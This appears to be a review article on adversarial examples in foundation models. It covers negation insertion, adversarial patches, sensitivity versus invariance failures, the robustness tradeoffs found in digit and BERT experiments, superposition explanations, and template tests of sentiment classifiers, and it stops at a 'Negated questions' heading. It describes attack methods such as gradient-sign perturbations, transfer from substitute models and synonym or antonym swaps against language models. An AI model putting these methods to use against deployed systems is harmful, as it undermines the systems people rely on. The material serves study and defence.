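# Adversarial examples in foundation models: inserted negation and image patches

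## What adversarial examples are, and the two ways a model can fail

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. It may be a photograph, a sentence or a computer file, and it is often only slightly altered. Two kinds of edit have become standard tests of foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted or prompted for many tasks. Negation insertion adds a "not" to a sentence, which usually reverses its meaning. An adversarial patch is a visible, confined region added to an image to control the model's answer. The two edits usually expose opposite faults. A model often fails to change its answer when an inserted "not" requires it to, whereas a patch makes the model change its answer when it shouldn't.

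The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make image networks misclassify photographs. At about the same time, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) computed edits that made a classifier label a handwritten 3 as a 7, and got malicious PDF files past a simple detector by adding as few as five to ten keywords. Attacks on simpler models are older. In 2004, researchers showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a filter while leaving it readable (Biggio and Roli, 2017, *Wild Patterns*). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a one-step method for images that needs little computation, which made adversarial examples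 easy to produce in bulk.

### A broad definition and a narrow one

Researchers have never settled on one definition. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to make a model produce a wrong output. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) expresses this in symbols, with f(x) for the model's answer on an input x and O(x) for the true label, meaning the answer that careful human readers or viewers would give. An adversarial example is then any x′ that someone constructs so that f(x′) ≠ O(x′).

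Here, x′ does not have to resemble an earlier input. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which an image-tagging model tagged only as "material". Goodfellow had looked for a setting odd enough to fool the model, and so counts the photograph as an adversarial example even though nobody altered its pixels.

Most researchers work with a narrower case, in which they slightly change an input that the model handles correctly and see whether its answer changes. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, require the result to resemble a valid input to a human, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) likewise starts from a small change to a real example. Researchers use the narrower case largely because it is convenient. The broad definition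 needs a true label for every input an attacker might produce, and paying people to supply those labels is slow and expensive. If the edit is small enough, the experimenter can copy the label from the original. Goodfellow calls this setup a toy game that is valuable for basic research, because it is clear and hard to win, but does not model real-world security. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes the same criticism of the literature on defences.

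Neither an inserted "not" nor an image patch fully fits the narrow definition. Inserting "not" is a small edit, but it usually changes the true label, so an experimenter who kept the old label would mark correct answers as wrong. A patch usually doesn't change the true label, but anyone can see it.

### Sensitivity and invariance

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can fail. Both definitions start from an input x that the model gets right, f(x) = O(x), and both limit the edited input x′ to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Here ‖x′ − x‖ is a distance between the edited input and the original, such as the largest change to any one pixel or the number of pixels changed, and ε is the largest distance the attacker is allowed.

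- **Sensitivity failure:** f(x′) ≠ f(x), on the assumption that O(x′) = O(x). The edit leaves the true label unchanged, but the model changes its answer.
- **Invariance failure:** f(x′) = f(x), although O(x′) ≠ O(x). The edit changes the true label, but the model keeps its answer. The edited input must still have a recognisable label, so an illegible scribble does not count.

In their example of an invariance failure, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but the model still answers "3". Without the limit ε, the attack would be trivial, because an attacker given an image of an 8 could submit an image of any other digit that the model misclassifies as an 8.

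Distance between sentences is harder to define. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, replace the numerical limit with a set of permitted edits. Synonym swaps should preserve the label, and they call a sensitivity failure under such swaps a "fickle" adversarial example. Swapping one word for its antonym should change the label, and they call an invariance failure there "obstinate". Other papers use "over-sensitive" and "over-stable". In one obstinate example, BERT, a pretrained language model that they had adapted to detect duplicate questions, classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates with 92.2% confidence. When "sameness" replaced "difference" in one of them, the model still classified them as duplicates, and its confidence rose to 97.6%.

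In both settings the experimenter makes an assumption about meaning that can be false. Chen and colleagues note that a synonym swap may turn "the whole race of human kind" into "the whole competition of human kind". They also give an example where changing "great" to the antonym "bad" doesn't change the label, because "the weather is bad, we should go out and have fun" still implies that we should have some outdoor activities. Images have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues edited 100 images of digits, staying within a limit that researchers had used to train robust classifiers. For 21 of them, at least 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit.

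### The four possible outcomes

A sentiment classifier correctly labels the sentence "The film was good" positive, and an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a banana "banana". An edit to either input may or may not change the true label, and it may or may not change the model's answer.

| | Model's answer stays the same | Model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True label stays the same** | **Correct.** "The movie was good": still positive. Banana with a plain sticker beside it: still "banana". | **Sensitivity failure.** "The movie was good": now negative. Banana with an adversarial patch beside it: now "toaster". |
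| **True label changes** | **Invariance failure.** "The film was not good": still positive. A lemon in the banana's place: still "banana". | **Correct, if the new answer is the new true label.** "The film was not good": now negative. A lemon in the banana's place: now "lemon". |

The phrase "sentiment flip" often causes confusion because it can refer to three of these cells. If inserting "not" changes the model's answer from positive to negative, the flip is correct. If the answer stays positive after "not" is inserted, the model has missed a flip. If replacing "film" with "movie" turns the answer negative, the model has flipped wrongly. The last two are failures, and they need opposite corrections, so a defence against one can worsen the other.

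A count of changed answers is therefore meaningful only if we know whether the edits changed the true labels. Negation tests often report flip accuracy, the share of negated inputs on which the model changes its answer as it should, so a high number is good. The same number of changed answers would be alarming in a synonym test, where the edits should leave the true labels unchanged.

The condition in the bottom right cell matters whenever there are more than two possible answers. If a picture of a banana is changed to show a lemon and the model's answer changes from "banana" to "toaster", the model has responded to the change but is still wrong. The table also assumes that the original answer was right. A classifier that labels every sentence negative will get "The film was not good" right without using the "not". Inserting "not" also doesn't always reverse a sentence's meaning. "The film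 was not only good but moving" is still praise.

### How an attacker computes an image edit

During training, a cost J(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an input x whose label is y, and the training program adjusts θ to bring that cost down. An attacker who has the parameters can run the calculation the other way, holding θ fixed and adjusting x to push the cost up. The gradient of the cost with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ, gives for each pixel the rate at which the cost rises as that pixel's value increases. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the same amount:

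x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Each pixel changes by ε in whichever direction raises the model's loss. In the best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet, an image network, classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after this change. The ε was 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

A linear model shows how such tiny changes can matter. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with every weight either +0.05 or −0.05. The attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the score, so all 10,000 add 5. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, raising the score from −2.5 to +2.5 raises the probability from about 8% to about 92%. In general, the score shifts by ε·m·n, where ε is the size of the change to each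 pixel, m is the average size of a weight, and n is the number of pixels. The shift therefore grows with the size of the image even when ε stays the same.

The shift is large because the attacker chooses the sign of each change so that the contributions add up. If the signs were chosen at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift in this example would be about 0.05, a hundredth as large. Szegedy and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments on handwritten digits. Random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, whereas computed edits less than a tenth as large left none correctly classified.

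Deep networks are not linear, however. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, but this hypothesis has held up less well than the gradient-sign method. It predicts that an image and its gradient-sign counterpart lie in a single region where the network's output is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found the two in different regions, with more non-linearity along the adversarial direction than along random ones. So the arithmetic shows how small changes can add up, but it does not explain why deep networks in particular fail.

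In a classroom replication, *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and attacked it on the 10,000 test images. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. They used the one-step method and projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps (here 20 steps of 0.01) and, after each one, returns any pixel that has changed too much to within the limit.

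| Largest change per pixel (ε) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after one step | 98.63% | 95.03% | 84.62% | 60.20% | 27.89% | 1.72% |
| Accuracy after 20 small steps | 98.63% | 93.90% | 75.14% | 32.47% | 6.02% | 0.41% |

The network correctly classified one image as a 7 with 99.9% confidence, but after a single step at ε = 0.15 it classified the image as a 1 with 70.7% confidence. Changes of this size are visible, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and Goodfellow and colleagues report that people read them without difficulty at ε = 0.25. These errors are therefore mostly sensitivity failures. The last figure in the 20-step row probably makes the network look more robust than it is, since twenty steps of 0.01 cannot move a pixel across the whole permitted range. The experiment demonstrates the method, but a tiny network on a toy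 task does not show how large pretrained models would fare.

Attackers also use gradients to compute patches, which are confined to one region of the image but can change the pixels there by large amounts. Text cannot be adjusted as smoothly, because a word cannot change by 0.01 as a pixel can. Hummel and colleagues also tested a spam classifier built on DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, with a fixed sequence of misspellings, extra spaces and a polite closing phrase. None of the spam messages they display was reclassified as legitimate. But they did not search for edits that would fool the classifier, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who did.

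### Access, transfer and success rates

Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internal parameters. An attack with that access is called white-box, and one without it is called black-box. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, treats white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test and black-box attacks as the more practical threat. A black-box attacker may see the model's probabilities, see only its final answer, or be unable to query it at all, and Goodfellow asks authors to specify which. An attacker who can query the model can find useful directions by trial and error. Recent methods typically need under 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

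An attacker who cannot query the target can train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and send the resulting examples to the target. This relies on transfer, which means that examples built to fool one model also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer among six digit classifiers and found that examples built on one produced error rates from 2% to 87% on another. These rates should be compared with each model's error on unedited digits. One of the six, which they had deliberately constrained very heavily, already misclassified 21.2% of the unedited digits, so its 21.1% error on examples from another network shows no transfer. Attacks built against several models at once transfer much better. In results that Goodfellow reproduces from earlier work, images computed to fool four networks cut the accuracy of a fifth, which was not used in the computation, to between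 0% and 6%.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. In one targeted attack, Szegedy and colleagues made a model classify unrelated photographs as "ostrich". Someone trying to get past face recognition into a secure building also needs a targeted attack, because the system must identify them as a person who has access. The distinction disappears for a classifier that can only answer "positive" or "negative", because only one wrong answer is possible.

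The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the edited input produces the failure the attacker wanted. Papers differ in what they count as an attempt and what they count as a success. In the digit replication, accuracy at ε = 0.15 fell from 98.63% to 60.20%, so the one-step attack succeeded on about 39% of the digits that the network had originally classified correctly, assuming the attack corrected none of the others. Chen and colleagues attacked a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and report success rates of 37% for synonym swaps and 57% for antonym swaps. A synonym swap succeeded if it wrongly changed the model's answer, while an antonym swap succeeded if the model kept an answer that should have changed. The attacker could also replace any number of words with synonyms but only one with an antonym, so comparing the two rates doesn't show which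 weakness is worse.

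## Theory: why resisting one kind of edit can worsen the other

The usual way to make a model robust is to train it to give the same answer on every input within some distance ε of a training example. This guards against sensitivity failures as long as no edit within ε changes the true label. Tramèr and colleagues derived what happens when this assumption is false and tested the result on digit classifiers.

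### The mismatch argument

They call a distance aligned with human judgement if, for any input x, every input with the same true label is closer to x than any input with a different label. In symbols, where O(x) is the true label of x, dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x). Otherwise the distance is misaligned.

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest edit that changes the true label of x. If the distance is misaligned around x, some input with the same label lies at least as far away as ε*(x). Suppose the model is trained to keep its answer constant for all edits up to size ε. If ε is below ε*(x), the model can still change its answer on that distant input, which is a sensitivity failure. If ε is at or above ε*(x), the protected range includes an input whose true label has changed, and a model that keeps its correct answer for x throughout the range must get that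 input wrong, which is an invariance failure.

Suppose the distance between two sentences is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced. "The film was not good" is one edit from "The film was good" but negative, while "The movie was great" is two edits away and still positive. A model that labels "The film was good" positive and never changes its answer within one edit must also label "The film was not good" positive. Cutting the range to zero edits removes that error but excludes even "The movie was good". Widening it to two edits includes "The movie was great" but also "The film was very bad", so any range wide enough to include a positive rewording also includes a negative sentence.

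For images, ε can be set so small that nobody would see a different object. But when text edits are measured by the number of words changed, the smallest possible edit is one word, and one word can reverse the meaning. One solution is to specify which edits are harmless, such as synonym swaps, and require the model's output to stay constant only under those. This requirement does not force errors on "not", as long as the swaps preserve meaning. Training on the swaps might still make a model less sensitive to "not", but only experiments can show whether it does.

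Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. If we had an aligned distance, we could keep one labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of its nearest example. By definition, the example from the correct class is always nearest, so this classifier never errs. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can set the distance between two inputs to 0 if they get the same label and 1 if they don't, and this distance is aligned. Anyone who could build an aligned distance would therefore not need the model it was meant to protect. This result concerns alignment over all inputs, though, and a cruder distance may still work for a limited set of edits.

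### The test on handwritten digits

To see whether real models fail in this way, Tramèr and colleagues needed images within a model's protected range that people would give a new label. For each test digit, their program searched the training set for a similar-looking image of a different digit, trying small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then changed the test digit to look more like that image, as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the edited images, mixed in with unedited ones. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

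The researchers ran these images through a model with a certified defence, meaning a proof that no edit within a stated limit can change the model's answer on a given input. At a limit of 0.4, the proof guaranteed 87% accuracy on the test set. On the 100 automated images, the model's answer matched the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labellers only about 60% of the time (the paper gives 60% in its introduction and 63% in its results section). On the handmade images, it matched the human labellers 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the answer stays the same, and for many of these images the answer should have changed.

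Models without certificates behaved similarly. On automated images whose label had changed at the 0.4 limit, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a model that keeps 60% accuracy under conventional attacks of the same size, agreed 8% of the time. These percentages are based on a few dozen images, but a further experiment also found that the larger the ε used in training, the less often the model agreed with people.

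The mismatch argument predicts errors only inside the protected range, but they found that training can also make a model wrongly keep its answer after larger edits. A model trained at ε = 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on label-changing edits of 0.3 and more, even though the same training gave almost no protection against conventional attacks of 0.3, under which accuracy was 6%.

Such a model can still classify 99% of ordinary digits correctly, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to how tidy the data are. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the dataset contains few of the in-between shapes on which an overly constant model would err. It also contains clues that survive an attack but have little to do with the digit's identity. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and changes of 0.4 per pixel do not destroy it.

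In a small mathematical model of this effect, the true label is the sign of a feature x₁, which equals +½ or −½. A second feature, x₂, equals +1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as x₁ in the curated data, but not in the wider world. An attacker who may change each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁ but not x₂. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore seems almost perfectly robust when scored against the original labels. But an edit of slightly more than ½ to x₁ changes the true label, while the classifier's prediction stays the same. One remedy is to vary the irrelevant features during training. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the digits, the models agreed with people more often, but those trained at a large ε still did worse than an undefended network.

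They chose digits because MNIST was the only image task on which anyone had trained models to withstand large edits, so it was the only one where the trade-off could show up clearly. The experiment does not measure how large the trade-off would be on other tasks, but the geometric argument still applies to them. In one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple. Random noise of the same total size, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, was imperceptible. No single limit on size can require a model to respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise. A limit on the area of an edit has the same problem, since a model that ignored every change inside a patch-sized region would also fail to detect a lemon that replaced a small banana there.

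### The counterpart in language

Chen and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in BERT and in RoBERTa, a similar model with a revised pretraining recipe. They trained both with SAFER, which randomly swaps words for supposed synonyms throughout training. On inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), 15 passes through the data cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 36% to 11% but raised that of antonym attacks from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the synonym rate fell from 31% to 10% and the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%. Accuracy on unedited sentences barely changed, so someone who checked only accuracy and synonym robustness would have seen a clear improvement.

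The mismatch argument does not by itself imply this result, because the permitted edits here were synonym swaps. But the synonyms were only approximate. The program chose words with similar vectors in GloVe, which represents words by the contexts they occur in, and in one attack it replaced "continued" with "incessant". Opposites often occur in similar contexts, so some of the swaps may have reversed the meaning. Training on those would teach a model to ignore reversals. Over half of the antonym attacks already worked before the robust training, so the trade-off made an existing weakness somewhat worse.

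The evidence on negation is mixed. Chen and colleagues also added "not" to verbs, or removed it, and tracked how often these attacks succeeded during SAFER training. They found a trade-off in detecting duplicate questions but no significant one in inference. They did not test sentiment.

Their own remedy, balanced adversarial training, uses both kinds of edit. For each sentence x, a program makes a synonym version x_s and an antonym version x_a. The better of their two variants adds this term to the usual training loss:

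λ · max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two sentences, m is a margin and λ sets the weight of the term. The term is zero only when the antonym version is at least m farther from the original than the synonym version is. Training therefore pushes the model toward distances that better match meaning. The table gives attack success rates on BERT, so lower is better. Its starting rate for antonyms on the inference task is about one percentage point higher than the rate in the paper's text.

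| Training | Inference: synonym | Inference: antonym | Question pairs: synonym | Question pairs: antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| Random synonym swaps (SAFER) | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Conventional adversarial training (A2T) | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

Balanced training improved on ordinary training in every column, but it lost much of SAFER's protection against synonyms. Its training also used the same kind of antonym swap as the test, and the paper reports no results for balanced models on negation. On BERT, A2T, which adds synonym attacks to the training data, reduced synonym failures without increasing antonym failures, and on question pairs it reduced both. On RoBERTa, antonym failures rose by one or two points. The trade-off in language therefore seems to depend on how, and how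 strongly, a model is trained to keep its answers constant.

### Recent large models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on a recent large language model by training it against harmless edits and then counting the reversals it missed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that defending against one class of attacks sometimes increases vulnerability to others, but this is a general remark based on earlier work.

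The nearest evidence comes from *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025), which compared models without retraining them. The researchers took 50 programming problems from LeetCode and edited the wording in up to ten cumulative steps. One kind of edit deleted words, and another swapped a pivotal word for its opposite, such as "max" for "min". They ran the models' code against the tests for the original problem. After deletions, 85% of the programs still passed. After swaps, the programs should have failed those tests, but only 54% did. Both figures come from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have replaced.

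The 54% probably overstates the models' performance, because a program can fail the old tests simply by being wrong, and the models failed 8–15% of the unedited problems. The deletions may also have been milder than the reported 90% of the prompt, because deleting a tenth of the remaining words ten times removes about 65%.

Still, one comparison looks much like the trade-off. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the function's descriptive name with a neutral one, the median pass rate after heavy deletion fell from above 85% to 65%. After a reversal, the median share of programs that still passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. The descriptive name had helped the models recognise a familiar problem, which made them more robust to deleted text but also more likely to overlook a changed instruction. Variants that reason at length before answering were no better at noticing reversals. But this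 comparison changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show how robustness training would affect such models.

### Why models are so sensitive to begin with

The mismatch argument explains how fixing sensitivity failures can cause invariance failures, but not why ordinary training produces sensitive models. One influential explanation attributes this sensitivity to the data, and a newer one attributes it to how networks store what they learn.

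Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from features of the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, and use labels y of +1 or −1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted edit to each input. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model also learns features that are useful but not robust, which an attacker can reverse with edits that people don't notice.

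Their best-known experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They edited each training image imperceptibly so that an existing network classified it as something else, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The edits must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

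The new labels in that version were random, which left it open to the objection in *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) that small edits can also add a little robust information about the new label. A second version of the experiment avoids this problem by giving every class one fixed wrong label, so that all the dogs, say, became "cats". A network that learned what dogs look like would then call real dogs cats and do badly on the test, but the accuracy was still 43.7%.

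On this account, adversarial examples can transfer between models because models trained on similar data will learn similar fragile features. But Ilyas and colleagues concede that there are other causes and cite adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that do not rely on such features.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the fragile features are useful outside supervised classification, where a network learns from labelled examples. They trained networks on images that kept only the fragile features, using supervised learning and three methods that need no labels. They scored each result relative to the same method on ordinary images. In the worst case among the four methods, the fragile features scored 0.307 and the robust ones 0.791. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained in the same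 way, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. A supervised classifier that relies on these features is still vulnerable, but the results weaken the claim that they are a general property of the data. This matters for foundation models because their pretraining often uses no human labels.

The rival account starts from superposition, the packing of more features into a network layer than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction, and when there are more features than dimensions the directions cannot all be at right angles. If h is the layer's state, vⱼ the direction of feature j and aⱼ its strength, then reading off feature j gives:

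vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i

The sum is interference. On ordinary inputs most features are absent, so the interference stays small. But an attacker can increase it by slightly activating many features at once. If 50 of them each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.2, the reading for j goes up by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, although j is absent.

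Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training against attacks reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a real image network, they could show only that this training reduced superposition, which they measured indirectly. They also propose that the invisible edits in the relabelling experiment carry interfering combinations of useful features. If that is right, the experiment does not favour either account.

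Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their toy task, the true label is the class with the most evidence in the input, so they could recompute it after every edit and count only genuine failures. They predicted the best attack from the geometry of the features, and a gradient search found attacks that closely matched it (cosine similarity of 0.92 or more, where 1 is a perfect match). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples. The task was the same, so the vulnerability came from compression rather than the data. Attack transfer between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% when correlations in the data pushed the networks towards the same arrangement of features.

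Interference explains attacks less consistently in vision transformers, a common type of image network. When Stevinson and colleagues forced ten classes through a two-dimensional layer, interference predicted the pattern of the attacks well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16 but attacks still succeeded, so interference at that layer can't be their main cause. The researchers therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

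The two accounts may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy network with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Training against attacks made the network drop exactly the 70 faint features, even at settings where ordinary training kept all 100. The design partly guarantees this result, because the attacker's budget was several times larger than any faint feature. But the result still suggests a mechanism for the trade-off, in which a network that discards features an attacker could easily disturb can no longer respond when one of them matters. Whether language models become less sensitive to "not" in this way is untested.

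## Paired-sentence tests: what models do when "not" is inserted

The most direct way to test whether a model responds to "not" is to decide how the word should change the answer, then give the model the same input with and without it. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. They use it when they can't specify the correct output for every input but can say how two outputs should be related. For a sentiment classifier, the tester doesn't need to label every sentence if a "not" in the right place can be expected to reverse the sentiment. The results mean little unless that expectation holds and the model classified the original sentence correctly.

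### Template tests of sentiment classifiers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models on one ability at a time. It uses three kinds of test. An invariance test looks for sensitivity failures by making an edit that should not change the answer, such as changing a place name. A directional test makes an edit that should move the answer a certain way. For instance, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the classifier's verdict more positive. In a minimum functionality test, the tester writes simple sentences with known labels and counts the model's errors, with no "before" sentence for comparison.

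The sentiment tests for negation are minimum functionality tests, so they are precursors of the paired design rather than examples of it. A program fills a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" with every combination of words from prepared lists ("didn't" or "can't say I", "love" or "like", "food" or "flight"). Google's commercial sentiment service misclassified 76.4% of the sentences from this template.

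In November 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues ran a larger set of tests on commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on BERT and RoBERTa. They had adapted BERT and RoBERTa to SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and both scored above 92% on it. The table gives failure rates in per cent. The tests in its first two rows contain no negation.

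| Example and expected answer | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That cabin crew is extraordinary": positive | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| "That is a private aircraft": neutral | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| "The food is not poor": positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "This aircraft is not private": neutral | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
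| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't": positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great": negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

The rows without negation partly make up for the missing "before" sentences. The three services nearly always recognised plain neutral sentences but failed on 40% to 74% of negated ones, so the negation probably caused the failures. For BERT and RoBERTa, the same row shows almost nothing about negation, because they failed on most neutral sentences even without it. SST-2 has only positive and negative labels, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral only if the model put the probability of "positive" between one third and two thirds.

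Most of the systems did far better when "not" was next to the word it negated than when it came at the end of the sentence or far before the adjective. RoBERTa was the exception on the sentence about the plane. Its failure rate was 7.2%, compared with 84.8% for BERT, so a model of this kind can learn to handle such sentences. The two networks are similar, and Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same reviews, so the difference probably comes from pretraining.

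But passing a negation test doesn't prove that a model has understood the negation. CheckList also tests whether a model can recognise duplicate questions. RoBERTa made no errors when one question asked how to become "a biased person" and the other how to become "a person who is not biased". But when the "not" and an antonym cancelled out, as in "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative", it wrongly labelled 88.6% of the pairs as different questions. A model that labelled questions as different whenever only one contained "not" would produce this pattern.

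Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SYNTHEVAL*, found something similar in DistilBERT trained on SST-2. Each row of their results compares a negated sentence containing "awful", which is positive or at least not hostile, with the same sentence containing "nice", which is negative.

| Template | Correct with "awful" | Correct with "nice" |
|---|---|---|
| "This book is not …" | 99.8% | 100.0% |
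| "I don't think this book is …" | 46.9% | 99.4% |
| "I can't find anything … to say about this book" | 6.0% | 88.7% |

DistilBERT was almost perfect on the plain "is not" sentences. On the more roundabout ones it mostly answered "negative", which is right when the negated word is "nice" and wrong when it is "awful". A test that used only negated praise would therefore have suggested that DistilBERT handles negation well. SiEBERT, a larger classifier trained on 15 sentiment datasets, did better on the two harder "awful" sentences, scoring 70.5% and 91.5%.

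Zhao and colleagues found these templates by generating 100,000 sentences, selecting those on which the classifier and a larger language model disagreed most, and looking for patterns. Because the search favoured sentences likely to cause errors, the percentages show which phrasings the classifier gets wrong, but not how often it would be wrong on ordinary reviews.

### Inserting "not" into existing reviews

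*Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (Karanam and Bhargav, 2026) paired each of about 200 short reviews with copies edited by rule, and ran the originals and copies through a DistilBERT classifier also trained on SST-2. The classifier kept its answer on every review after a synonym swap, on 98.5% after a typing error and on 96.5% after a change of word order. When the rule inserted "not", the classifier correctly changed its answer on 28.5% of reviews, or about 57 in 200.

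Taken at face value, these figures mean that the model keeps its answer both when it should and when it shouldn't. But they are hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores that Zhao and colleagues got on "This book is not nice" from the same type of model with the same training data. The two teams may have used different copies of the model, but the gap more likely comes from how Karanam and Bhargav made their sentences.

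Karanam and Bhargav's program turned "the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence" into "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence". This isn't grammatical English, and it is unclear what label a careful reader would give it. Many reviews also contain more than one judgement. One in the sample credits a film with meaning to be an outrageous dark satire and then complains that "its ambitions far exceed the abilities", so a "not" in either half would leave the judgement in the other unchanged. Karanam and Bhargav don't describe checking whether readers would reverse their verdict on the edited reviews, so an unknown share of the 71.5% counted as failures may be correct answers.

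The negation test may also have been scored wrongly. Two of their sample failures come from this test, and in both the classifier changed its answer from negative to positive, though they define a changed answer as a success here. Perhaps the filter they used to pick samples caught every changed answer, whatever the test. Or perhaps the program scored negation backwards, in which case the classifier changed its answer on 71.5% of the reviews. They assume that it usually kept its answer, but the printed examples don't support this. The average change in confidence, 0.0145, doesn't show which explanation is right, since a classifier can be as confident in its new answer as it was in the old one.

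The 28.5% is therefore not a usable estimate of how often DistilBERT misses a "not". Repeating the experiment with a few people labelling both versions of each review would give one, and would take little work.

Nobody appears to have published a paired test of sentiment negation on the large general-purpose models of 2026. The evidence on how such models respond to "not" comes from other tasks, mostly question answering.

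### Negated questions

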